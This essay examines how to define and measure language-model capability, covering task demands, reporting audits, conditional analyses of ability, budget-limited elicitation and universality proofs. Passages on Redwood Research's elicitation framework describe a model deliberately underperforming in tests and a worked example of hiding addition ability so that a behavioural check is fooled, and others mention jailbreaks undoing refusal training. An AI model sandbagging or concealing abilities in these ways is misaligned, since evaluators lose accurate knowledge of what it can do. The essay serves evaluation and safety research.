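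The answer format can also make results misleading. Some networks that could only choose from a fixed list of labels confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. This seemed very unlike human vision, but when Firestone and a colleague gave people a similarly short list, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

Firestone's remedy is to adjust the test conditions until they are fair to both people and networks, but some differences remain. Nine networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. People and networks chose between the same two answers, so Firestone considers this a real difference. Comparisons can also be unfair when critics score machines against an inflated idea of human competence, a habit *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*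 calls "anthropofabulation".

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied the same concern to language models. Developmental psychologists use "task demands" to mean difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a young child may know the answer but not understand the question. Such demands affect younger children more than older ones, and Hu and Frank asked whether they also affect smaller language models more than larger ones.

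Hu and Frank tested 13 open base models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. One comparison used number patterns and trick questions. The models either wrote the answer, which Hu and Frank classed as more demanding, or were scored on which of the given answers they assigned a higher probability. In one trick question, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, although $3 comes to mind first. In the other comparison, the researchers either asked the models about language (which sentence is more grammatical, or which word comes next) or read the answer off the probabilities that the models assigned to the text. Asking is more demanding because the model has to understand the question as well as the language.

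The less demanding method generally gave better results, and the gap tended to shrink as models grew. The relationship with size was statistically significant for number patterns, grammar and word prediction, but not for the trick questions. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training. On number patterns and word prediction, the less demanding method gave better results earlier.

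Part of the gap for number patterns may come from guessing. A model that picks at random from a short list of answers is sometimes right, but one that writes random digits almost never is, so guessing alone can produce a larger gap for weak models. This objection does not apply to the grammar test, where both methods have the model choose between two sentences. However, the evidence there was the weakest of the three significant results (p = 0.046). Hu and Frank also used only one prompt for each direct question. Still, their results make it hard to claim that an identical prompt is equally fair to a small model and a large one.

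Defenders of a stated procedure can accept these findings and still dispute the conclusion drawn from them. A customer who needs written answers gains little from a model that would only have assigned the right answer a higher probability than the others in a list. Understanding the question and writing the answer are part of the task for that customer, so a test that removes them doesn't measure the ability the customer needs. Hu and Frank themselves say the method should depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

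A more general reply is that critics can challenge and replace a stated procedure. The second team in the patch experiment knew how the first had selected its patches, so it could change the selection and see whether the conclusion held. Jo and Wilson could compare a benchmark's wording with alternatives only because its designers had published the wording. When a researcher reports that a model can't do something but doesn't describe the test, nobody else can check the test for flaws.

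After a test is revised, new scores are not comparable with old ones until somebody reruns the earlier models. Revision also takes time. If a fixed test misses a dangerous ability, a better test next year will not help whoever must decide this week whether to release the model. The reply is therefore much stronger for scientific claims and product comparisons than for judgments about worst-case risk.

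### How often researchers state the procedure

The defence also depends on researchers stating their procedures, and most leave out important parts. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 academic papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. The full text was retrievable and machine-readable for 4,766 of them. The table shows how often researchers disclosed each detail where it applied to the model they tested.

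| Detail | Share of full-text papers that include it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| All applicable settings | 1.2% |

The share of papers disclosing all applicable settings rose slowly, from 0.6 percent in 2023 to 3 percent in early 2026. Disclosure also varies by field. Among medical papers, 28 percent gave an evaluation date, compared with 5 percent of coding papers.

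Some papers don't even identify the model clearly. In 185 papers from 2026, the strongest model that Gringras and Salahshoor could identify was GPT-3.5 or older. Only 33 of these papers name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3, and most of the others refer only to "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many different models. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore had to guess, and they treated it as a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. They also cite an earlier audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, in which 97 percent of the papers gave the model version but only 49 percent gave the exact prompt.

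Missing dates made it harder for the auditors to answer their main question, how far the tested models lagged behind the best available at the time. They measured the lag on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150. When a paper gave no evaluation date, they assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication, which produced a median lag of 10.45 points. Assuming no delay raised the median to 14.84, and assuming a full year lowered it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the scale, the median lag was 3.52, though those papers may differ from the rest in other ways.

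Gringras and Salahshoor used a DeepSeek language model to extract the details, so it may have missed or misread some disclosures. They stress that omitting a detail does not make a result wrong. But they estimate that 52.5 percent of abstracts present conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. A doctor who reads in such an abstract that AI fails at diagnosis may never learn that the researchers tested one small model without web search.

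The proposed 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, covers details such as the exact model version, the date, the reasoning mode and the tools. A completed checklist would let a reader who doubts a negative result repeat the test and change one condition at a time to see whether the failure persists. It would not show that the researchers chose a good procedure.

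## Definitions that limit which procedures count

Even with a complete description of a test, readers must still decide whether success or failure under that procedure is good evidence about the model. The definitions discussed so far count either every procedure or only one. Others count only procedures that meet some condition. Some conditions concern why the model succeeds, and count right answers only if the model got them by doing the task. Others concern resources, and count a procedure only if it fits a certain budget or a certain kind of person could carry it out.

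### Right answers for the wrong reason

On the orthodox definition, a model can do whatever it does reliably under some set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin think this credits models with abilities they lack. Suppose their vase expert, Kevin, sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have seen all of these vases before and memorised which were genuine. Or he may only be picking out the worn vases, which in this collection happen to be the forgeries. In either case, he would do badly with a new collection.

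Language models also succeed through shortcuts and memorisation. BERT's shortcuts on inference tests resemble sorting vases by wear. Harding and Sharadin cite a study which found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a public dataset of causes and effects, so its success on those questions was poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

Their simplest examples involve addition. A user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct. In another version, the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to print 57. Neither answer is evidence that the model can add. UNIFORM, the imaginary program that picks every token at random, would also print 57 about once in 50,000 tries if its vocabulary had 50,000 tokens and "57" were one of them.

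A longer test with varied questions exposes all three. A model that always prints 57 gets nearly all other sums wrong, and UNIFORM's chance of getting ten sums right in a row is about 1 in 10⁴⁷. But a longer test does not expose memorised answers or shortcuts that work on every question in it. To exclude those, Harding and Sharadin add a condition about why the model gives the answers it does.

### The conditional analysis

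One definition adapts an old philosophical idea, that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. It is doubtful that language models try to do anything in the ordinary sense, so the definition replaces trying with a condition on what best explains the model's output. A model M can do a task T if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which the following holds reliably across the relevant questions: if the best explanation of M's output is that it is directed at T, then M succeeds at T.

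Harding and Sharadin call such an output a case of the model "trying", but their account does not depend on the word. An attempt in this sense can fail. If a model answers 56 to 23 + 34 and 57 to 24 + 34, both answers are wrong, but the best explanation may still be that the model is adding.

A good explanation predicts what would happen if circumstances were different, which suggests a behavioural test. An output is directed at the task if:

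- it changes when testers change a part of the input that matters to the task, and
- it stays the same when they change a part that does not matter.

If a model is really adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should still be 57 when "What is 23 + 34?" becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model instructed to print 57 fails because it prints 57 whatever the numbers are. The model that picks a random number fails because rewording the question triggers a new draw, which matches the old one only about one time in eleven. UNIFORM fails for the same reason. Testers can also check directly whether a model is only following the user's instruction by changing the 57 in it to 62 and seeing whether the model prints 62.

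Harding and Sharadin build the test into a protocol for evaluating models:

1. Decide what counts as the task and as success, and prepare many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts and sampling rules.
3. Collect an answer to every question under each set of conditions.
4. Discard the answers that are not directed at the task, using a test chosen in advance.
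5. Conclude that the model can do the task if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the answers that remain.

Let a be the share of answers that count as attempts, q the success rate among them, and c the success rate among the discarded answers. The ordinary score is then

S = aq + (1 − a)c,

but the protocol's verdict depends on q. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 200 questions and gets 108 of the other 120 right. Its ordinary score is 54 percent, but q is 90 percent. For a model that has memorised a benchmark, the ordinary score may be high while a is close to zero, because almost all of its success comes from the second term.

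This separates two effects that a plain score combines. Harding and Sharadin suggest that putting solved examples in a prompt raises a, because the examples show the model which task to do, whereas writing out intermediate steps raises q. They also think that training a model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests mostly lowers a, partly because a little further training or a "jailbreak" (a prompt designed to get round refusals) easily undoes the effect. On this analysis, gpt-oss's score of zero from refusing biology questions was not evidence of inability, because refusing a question is not attempting it.

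### Weaknesses of the behavioural test

Harding and Sharadin offer the behavioural test as only one way to apply their definition, and they acknowledge its limits. The test can't distinguish between abilities that always produce the same behaviour, and understanding language and tracking very well which words occur together may be two such abilities. In translation, nearly any change to the input matters to the task, so testers may have no irrelevant changes to make. It is also unclear how much testers must reword a memorised question before they are no longer testing memory. Since the same behaviour can have several explanations, testers may have to examine the computations inside the model.

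A model that adds perfectly would also fail the test if a tester changed 23 + 34 to 24 + 33, because the sum is still 57. Testers can easily fix this by using only changes that alter the right answer.

Models with unstable answers are harder to deal with. A model that is adding, but not very well, might answer 57 to one wording of a question and 56 to another. Under a strict reading, the test discards both answers as non-attempts. If wrong answers tend to be less stable than right ones, as seems likely, the protocol will discard many failed attempts and q will be too high. This could matter a good deal, since Jo and Wilson found that small models' scores can shift considerably with wording. Harding and Sharadin advise evaluators to be wary when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions and to trust a result less when they have discarded many answers, but they don't say how many discarded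 answers are too many.

The test also doesn't distinguish what the model can do from what its harness does for it. Suppose a harness sends every sum to a calculator and has the model copy out the result. The output changes with the numbers and not with the wording, so the model passes. Harding and Sharadin say that their condition rules out contrived procedures, such as prompts that contain the answer. It rules out those prompts if the tester changes the question but not the supplied answer, because the model will then repeat an answer that is now wrong. But a calculator responds to the new question. To exclude it, they would have to treat the model and harness together as a new model, as they do for complex harnesses. The condition therefore excludes luck and memorised answers better than it excludes outside help.

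### Whether "would if it tried" is the right condition

Philosophers have argued about conditional analyses for more than a century. G. E. Moore adopted the idea from David Hume in 1912 to explain free will, but most philosophers had given it up by the early 1970s (Kittle 2023, *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*).

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, revived it, partly because they found the orthodox account too permissive. In one of their examples, Susie, a small child who rarely even hits the dartboard, says she can hit the bullseye on her next throw. On the orthodox account, her claim is true because it is possible that she will. Yet few people would accept her claim, or accept that she would hit the bullseye if she tried. This example is less of a problem for the machine-learning version of the orthodox account, which requires reliable success.

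But the simple conditional analysis faces counterexamples of its own. J. L. Austin described a skilled golfer who tries an easy shot and misses, even though he was able to make it. Harding and Sharadin can accept this, because they require success to be reliable rather than certain. Keith Lehrer's example is more troublesome. A man has such a severe phobia of red sweets that he cannot try to take one from a bowl. The analysis implies that he can take one, because he would succeed if he tried, but it seems that he can't.

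A language model could be in the same position if training stopped it from ever attempting hate speech, whatever the prompt. Harding and Sharadin agree that such training would have removed the ability. But it might still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, although they are not sure this claim has a definite truth value. Their protocol can't settle the question, because a is zero and there are no answers left from which to calculate q.

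Harding and Sharadin suggest a repair taken from Mandelkern and colleagues, who say that a person can do something if some action is "practically available" to her and trying to do that action would lead her to do the thing. The action need not be the thing itself. For example, a man who concentrates on breathing normally will breathe oddly, but he can breathe normally by getting on with his work. Taking a red sweet is not practically available to a man with a phobia of red sweets, so he can't do it. Harding and Sharadin propose to measure how available an action is to a language model by the probability of the outputs that would count as performing it.

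Kittle argues that this kind of repair is circular. On the most plausible accounts, trying to do something is simply acting, so asking whether a person can try is asking what she can do, which the analysis was supposed to explain. He adds that a man who did not know about his phobia could sensibly decide to take a sweet and still be unable to. Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, give a similar example of a woman whose therapist has misled her into thinking she has no phobia. They likewise object that conditional analyses take for granted the ability to perform basic actions, such as raising an arm, and conclude that probably none will succeed. Some philosophers are still developing the approach. Boylan and Schultheis, in *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*, apply it to sentences such as "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night", which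 often implies that he did lift it.

These objections are weaker against an account of language models than against a general theory of human ability. A model's most basic action is to produce a token, and its architecture and weights determine a score for every token in the vocabulary. Testers can therefore describe which actions are available to it without first explaining what "can" means. Kittle also objects that asteroids and enzymes can do things although they can't try, but Harding and Sharadin require only an explanation of the model's outputs, not a mind.

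Measuring availability by probability requires a cut-off. An output with a one-in-a-million probability is hardly available to someone who asks once, but it is available to someone who can draw ten million samples and recognise the right one. This measure therefore makes a model's ability depend on the user's resources.

The user's knowledge of what to ask also limits which procedures count. Mandelkern and colleagues describe a woman, Lizzie, facing a hundred buttons, one of which wins a prize. She may press only one and doesn't know which one wins. She is able to press each button, including the winning one, but it is not clearly true that she is able to win the prize. Someone with a hundred presses could certainly win it. Similarly, any user can type a prompt that works, but finding it may take many tries.

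### Capability within a budget

A definition can include such limits explicitly. Let b be a budget, and define

C(M, T, b) = max S(M, e, T), taken over every procedure e that costs no more than b.

This is the reach R when the class E contains only the procedures within the budget b. It never falls as b grows, because a larger budget allows every procedure that a smaller one does. The budget may consist of money, tokens, computing power, training examples or hours of expert work. It may also be a number of attempts, as in pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Usable information, a related idea in information theory, is the information that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

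Under this definition, the ranking of two models can reverse as the budget grows. Suppose two models have the following best scores on a set of programming problems.

| Budget per problem | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 25% |
| $10 | 44% | 39% |
| $100 | 48% | 53% |
| $1,000 | 52% | 67% |

Each tenfold increase in the budget adds 4 points to A's score and 14 to B's. If x is the base-10 logarithm of the budget in dollars, the scores are equal when

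40 + 4x = 25 + 14x,

so x is 1.5 and the budget is about $32. This could happen if A wrote better first drafts but B was better at correcting its programs after running them. A is then the more capable model below $32 and B above it. Testers who allow $1 a problem would rank A first, and testers interested only in the highest score that money can buy would rank B first.

The same curves show the price of reaching a required score. Reaching 60 percent costs about $316 a problem with B, and would cost $100,000 with A if its trend continued that far. Reaching 40 percent costs $1 with A and about $12 with B. Harding and Sharadin similarly propose measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by the computing power needed for the fine-tuning.

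Real budgets are harder to compare because they combine several resources. A criminal group with plenty of money but no expertise in machine learning might get more or less from a given model than a graduate student with the expertise but little money. One actor's C is certain to be at least as high as another's only if that actor has at least as much of every resource.

The definition also has to specify whether b covers the cost of finding a procedure or only of using it. Experts might take six months to find a prompt that anyone can then copy for free. If b covers only use, C stays the same when the experts find the prompt, as does the reach. If b also covers the search, C rises for people with small budgets when the experts publish the prompt, even though the model's weights have not changed. OpenAI included the search when it imagined an adversary with several million dollars to spend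 on gpt-oss. Including the search is more realistic for judging danger, but it makes a model's capability depend partly on what is publicly known.

### Limits based on who or what might cause harm

Evaluators can base the limit on the people they are worried about instead of on a sum of money. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, defines a capability as an upper bound on the score that particular models will achieve on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be how many backdoors (hidden security holes) a model puts into a company's code each month. Testers build similar tasks, get the most dangerous performance they can on them, and estimate from the results what could happen in the real deployment.

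The best score that testers find is a lower bound on a model's best attainable performance, but it can also serve as an upper bound on what attackers will achieve. If a strong team of testers gets a model to solve 30 percent of a set of dangerous tasks, the model's best attainable score is at least 30 percent. If the team is also better at this than anyone who will attack the model, attackers should get no more than about 30 percent.

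Redwood Research calls this human-bounding elicitation. The testers stand in for an attacker who might prompt the model, build a harness for it or fine-tune it, and they must be at least as capable as that attacker, judged by "labor and skills". A team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, probably outnumbers all the likely lone-wolf terrorists combined and has more skill per person, but it could not match the whole community of people who work on open models. However, once that community publishes a new method, the testers can use it just as the terrorists can. The testers must then keep repeating their tests as methods improve, and the developer must be able to respond if the results get worse, which it can do while the model stays secure on its servers.

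A model may also cause harm without any attacker. Something it encounters in use may trigger dangerous behaviour that the testers never saw, perhaps because the model deliberately underperformed in their tests. Redwood Research uses the term "generalization-bounding elicitation" for setting an upper bound on how badly a model could behave in this way. The testers replace the untrusted model with one that behaves at least as dangerously as the original might in deployment.

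A budget in dollars doesn't describe this risk, because nobody is paying to bring out the behaviour. The procedures that count are the inputs and conditions the model will be given in use. Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test may not help either. Suppose a model hides its ability to add by always giving one more than the sum, so it answers 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34. Its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording, so they pass as attempts at addition. Since they are all wrong, testers following the protocol would conclude that the model can't add. The full definition works better here, because "adding and then adding one more" explains the answers better than "adding" does. But testers would have to think of that explanation, which would be much harder if the errors followed a less obvious pattern.

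### Whether the conditions depend on the evaluator's purpose

These definitions would be more objective if their conditions did not depend on what the evaluator wanted to know, but Kittle gives a reason to doubt that this is possible. Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. No set of "normal conditions" covers them both, so what it means to say that either of them can do it depends on the conditions the speaker has in mind. Sometimes those conditions are plainly abnormal, as when an army officer asks whether a bridge can hold soldiers marching in step.

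Evaluators who use Harding and Sharadin's analysis also have to choose the task, the required reliability and the changes that count as relevant. They should make only changes that the model could encounter where it will be used. If Kevin works for an auctioneer who handles only vases he has memorised, he has the ability to spot forgeries in that job, though not in general. These choices depend on a purpose, but once evaluators have made them, anyone can check how the model's outputs change. The officer's question about the bridge likewise has a definite answer, even though it depends on what the officer plans to do.

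The choice of budget depends more directly on purpose, because nothing about a model makes $300 per problem the right amount. Evaluators can agree on a figure to make comparisons fair, as Adamczewski and Bloom did for the Erdős problems, but they then have something close to a fixed procedure and face the same complaint that the choice is arbitrary. Or they can match the figure to the budget of a particular attacker or customer, which makes the purpose part of the definition.

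Evaluators could avoid choosing a single budget by reporting C, the best attainable score, for a wide range of budgets. They would still have to choose a unit, and a model that uses many cheap tokens may look better when budgets are measured in dollars than in tokens. They also can't measure C directly, because at each budget they know only the best score anyone has found. The true maximum may be furthest above that score at large budgets, where the most procedures remain untried.

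## What a model could compute and what it does compute

With an unlimited budget, the best attainable score hardly depends on the model. Suppose a model can only copy text. A tester builds a harness that reads the question "What is 23 + 34?", adds the numbers itself and tells the model to "Repeat 57". The model prints 57. It gets every other sum right the same way, so by the orthodox definition it can add.

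The trick works for any task with answers that a computer could calculate. Let g(x) be the right answer to question x, and let e_g be the procedure that calculates g(x) and asks the model to repeat it. If E contains every possible procedure, then for any model M that copies reliably,

R(M, E, T) ≥ S(M, e_g, T) ≈ 100 percent.

Every finite benchmark is within a model's reach, because a table of the correct answers is a simple program, and reach includes what the model could do under procedures that nobody has found. Even an open mathematical problem is within reach if it has a solution, since some possible harness contains that solution.

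Copying models still get perfect scores under both a single template for all questions and Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis. A definition that gives every copying model a perfect score is useless for telling models apart, so defenders of the orthodox view have to exclude some procedures.

### Where the right answer comes from

When a model prints a correct sum, the work may have happened in any of three places:

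- **In the procedure.** The harness computes each answer and the model passes it on.
- **In a program that the prompt carries.** The prompt contains a table of one-digit sums and instructions for carrying, and the model follows them. The prompt is the same for every question.
- **In what the model has learned.** The prompt only asks for the sum, and the weights already contain a way of working it out.

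Testers can find out whether correct answers come from the harness, the prompt or the model by changing one thing at a time. If the harness supplies the answers, testers can replace the model with a few lines of code that copy them, and the score will stay the same. If the prompt contains a program, changing the program should change the answers. For example, if the prompt gives instructions for addition in base eight, where 7 + 5 makes 14, a model that follows them will answer 64 for 27 + 35, while a model that relies on ordinary arithmetic will answer 62. If the model has learned to add, it will still get sums right after testers delete the instructions.

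A model that executes a written program can follow instructions, which a mere copier cannot, but this ability is the same whether the instructions describe addition or something else. Many real prompts fall between a program and a request. Three solved examples may lead a model to use a method it has already learned, or they may give it enough information to work out a new one.

### A universal computer in a prompt

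Several mathematical results seem to support the most generous definition of capability, because they show that a language model can execute any program. They use the Turing machine, an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, it can therefore carry out any mechanical calculation.

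In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that a single transformer (the architecture behind most language models), with weights they choose by hand, can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. The prompt is a program in a small language with instructions such as "write 1 on tape A" and "jump to another instruction if the current cell holds 1". The transformer executes the program by writing out each step as a token, and it rereads these tokens to work out what the tapes contain.

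The proof rules out some trivial explanations. The transformer can't have memorised every function, since there are infinitely many functions and it has finitely many weights. The prompt can't list every answer, because it is finite and there can be infinitely many possible inputs. The tokenizer and the program that reads the final answer can't compute every function either, because they run in time proportional to the length of their input or output, and some functions take longer than that to compute. The time limit alone wouldn't stop them from doing addition, which also takes only linear time, but Qiu and colleagues use the same tokenizer for every function, so they can't tailor it to addition.

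However, the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training ever produces them. It also assumes exact arithmetic, a simplified form of attention and unlimited output length, whereas commercial models use fixed precision and a limited context.

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) translated a small universal Turing machine into 2,027 rules, each specifying what to write after a particular pair of symbols. They put all the rules into a prompt for a trained model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. A loop outside the model shows it two symbols at a time, adds its reply to the end of a growing string, and moves one symbol along. The string maintained by this loop is the memory.

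Schuurmans and colleagues tested Gemini on all 2,027 pairs of symbols, and it answered every one correctly. With the temperature at zero and the random seeds fixed, its reply depends only on the prompt and the two symbols it is given, so these tests cover calculations of any length. The researchers conclude that Gemini in this loop is already a general-purpose computer.

The same paper proves that a far simpler system, a 4-gram model, is also universal. A 4-gram model is a table that gives the next token based on the previous three, and in the same kind of loop such a table can imitate any Turing machine. That does not mean it can translate French. A system can be universal and have almost no useful abilities, so universality is a poor measure of capability. The experiment does show that Gemini can find the right rule in a long prompt and apply it without a single error.

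Simulating a computer this way is also extremely slow. If the string is n symbols long, moving the simulated tape head one cell to the left takes 2n calls to the model, and moving it one cell to the right takes

n(n − 1)² + 3n

calls. For a string of 100 symbols, that is 980,400 calls for one move to the right. Almost any realistic budget would exclude the procedure.

In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) repeated the demonstration with Meta's Llama 4 after Google retired the Gemini version that they had also tested. Anyone can download Llama 4's weights. They needed only 1,857 rules, and an automated search improved the prompt by feeding back the rules that the model had got wrong. They argue that because some prompt exists for every computable behaviour, a failure to elicit a behaviour is in principle a failure of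 prompting. In their view, training adds no computing power but makes it easier for people to find a suitable prompt, which they call "programmability".

This is the most extreme form of the orthodox view, and the proof supports it only in a weak sense. The proof shows that a model can do a task when its input contains a program for that task, but someone who had the program could run it on a laptop instead. Lewandowski and colleagues also acknowledge that the difficulty of computations limits what people can elicit in practice. A definition of capability would do better to build on programmability than on universality, because only programmability varies from model to model.

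### One pass and many steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of operations one after another before it produces a token. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) makes this limit precise for transformers whose numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the input. In one pass, such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of components that grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

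Suppose someone shuffles five cups n times and the model has to say where each cup ends up. Most theorists believe this problem lies outside TC⁰, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of this kind can solve it in one pass for every n. But if the model can write down the cups' positions after each shuffle, every step is easy. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal prove that problems like this one can be solved if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length. If the number of steps can grow polynomially with the input's length, slightly generalised transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

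Testers can learn more about trained models from limits of this kind than from universality theorems. A proof that no weights can solve a problem in one pass applies to any trained model that meets its assumptions, whereas a proof that some weights can solve the problem doesn't show that a company's trained weights can. Different assumptions rule out different problems. Qiu and colleagues cite a proof that transformers without intermediate steps cannot determine whether a string has an odd number of 1s, but Merrill and Sabharwal's weaker assumptions do not rule this out, because the problem is in TC⁰.

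A model can compute less when a procedure demands an immediate answer than when it allows written steps. This is a reason to count the steps as the model's own work, even though they use the sampling loop as memory. Unlike a calculator, which contributes a result, the loop only stores what the model has written.

### Prompts that steer a model to one word

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) measured how far short prompts can steer trained models. The researchers took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and chose a target for the next token. They then searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's top choice. The models took no intermediate steps, so they had no memory beyond the prompt and the passage. When the target was the token that actually came next in Wikipedia, the researchers found such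 a prompt more than 97 percent of the time for each of the three models tested, two from Falcon and one from Llama.

They also tried targets drawn evenly from the whole range from most to least likely token. For Falcon-7B, 46 percent of these were reachable. In some cases, adding four or fewer tokens made one of the least likely continuations the most likely. All these figures are lower bounds.

Bhargava and colleagues disregard the trivial solution in which the tester's input overwrites the model's output with the target. But their search used the target to find the prompt, and it looked for a new prompt each time. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 (2¹⁶) tokens, so naming one takes 16 bits. A ten-token prompt can carry up to 160 bits, which is more than enough to specify the answer. Calling an answer reachable therefore means that some prompt will produce it, which may not help a person who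 doesn't already know the answer.

Requiring one prompt to serve many questions removes most of this freedom. If a thousand questions have unrelated 16-bit answers, listing them all takes 16,000 bits, and a ten-token prompt could hold at most ten of the answers. A limit on prompt length therefore excludes large tables of answers but still allows short programs, such as the instructions for column addition, which fit on a page and cover every possible sum.

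### Networks with random weights

Parts of a procedure other than the prompt can also account for a model's performance. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) set a transformer's inner layers to random values and trained only its embedding and unembedding layers. The embedding layers turn each token and its position into a list of numbers, and the unembedding layer turns the final list into scores for the next token. The model's width is the length of those lists. The table shows median accuracy over ten runs.

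| Task | Random inner layers, width 1,024 | Random inner layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding the value that goes with a marker in a list | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Checking that brackets balance | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

Zhong and Andreas conclude that transformers have some algorithmic abilities before training, and that suitable inputs can bring them out. In modular addition, the model also solved sums that the researchers had kept out of training, which is good evidence that the outer layers had not simply stored the answers. When the researchers trained only the unembedding layer, the model learned 48 percent of the training sums but solved less than 1 percent of the new ones.

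Even so, the trained layers contributed to the solution. Modular addition resembles adding hours on a clock face, and training had arranged the numbers' embeddings in circles. This arrangement made the problem easy enough for the random layers to combine the numbers. Zhong and Andreas suggest that a wide random network already performs many small computations in different subspaces of its activity, and that the embeddings steer the input to a useful one. This fits their finding that random layers could imitate very small networks, but that errors rose sharply as the target network's width went from 12 to 16 and then to 32.

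The random network's inner weights contained a computation that would produce sums once someone found the right encoding. But finding that encoding took many examples of correct sums, and training embeddings is already a kind of fine-tuning that changes few parameters. The result describes random inner weights with trained outer layers, and it does not show that ordinary trained models add in the same way.

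Lewandowski and colleagues went further and made random networks universal. They trained a codebook, a pair of small networks that translate between the Turing machine's symbols and the vectors the frozen network processes. At width 64, every training run produced a codebook that let the network follow all 1,857 rules. The growing string outside the network again provided the memory.

The random network's contribution is harder to determine here because the codebook was trained on the same rules the network had to follow. Writing down the rule table for the 249 symbols takes roughly 1,857 × log₂ 249, or about 15,000 bits. A codebook that assigns 64 numbers to each symbol has about 16,000 adjustable numbers, which could hold much of the table. The frozen network still had to combine the two symbols in each pair, since the codebook translates them one at a time.

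### The rock that implements every program

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what makes a physical object a computer. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton (a machine that moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules). A rock changes from moment to moment, so it passes through a series of different states. If an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B, we can label the rock's first and third states "A" and its second and fourth "B", and under that labeling the rock has followed the automaton's rules.

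David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the object must match the automaton in circumstances that did not arise, as well as in its actual history. For example, it must be true that the object would have moved to state A if it had started in state B. Putnam's labels don't establish this, because he assigned them only to states that the rock actually went through. Chalmers found this requirement still too weak, since a rock fitted with a clock and a dial can meet it for automata that take no input. He therefore also required the automaton's states to have separate parts that correspond to separate parts of the object.

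Counterfactual conditions exclude the model that always prints 57, but not the harness that adds or the random network with its codebook, because those two systems do compute. Chalmers's requirement of matching parts suggests a way to identify which part of each system does the computing. If the harness does the addition, a description that assigns it to the model matches the computation to the wrong part.

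### Usable information

Ordinary information theory cannot assign credit to the parts either. The question "23 + 34" already determines the answer, so in Shannon's sense it contains all the information about the sum before any model has seen it. Processing can never increase that information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure instead what a limited observer can get out of the data. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the observer can use. The usable information that X gives about Y is

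I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y | X) is the smallest average value of −log₂ f[X](Y) over the rules f in V. Here f[X](Y) is the probability that the rule gives to the true answer after seeing X, and ∅ means that the observer sees nothing. If V contains every possible rule, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information.

Suppose X is two fair coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. The observer can predict Y only by converting a weighted sum of the tosses into a probability. No such rule beats a constant guess of 50 percent, so the observer's uncertainty about Y is 1 bit with or without X, and the usable information in X is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If a model compares the tosses and outputs whether they differ, the observer can predict Y from that output with arbitrarily little error, so the output provides 1 bit of usable information. Shannon's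 measure is 1 bit in both cases, so it does not reflect the model's contribution.

This suggests measuring that contribution by comparing the usable information in the model's output with that in its input. If a harness compares the tosses first and puts the result in the prompt, the observer could have read it there, and the model adds nothing. The same holds for "Repeat 57" if the observer can copy but not add. The drawback is that testers have to choose V. An observer learns nothing new from any model's answer, even a correct one, if they can already do the whole task or can't even copy numbers.

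### Control tasks

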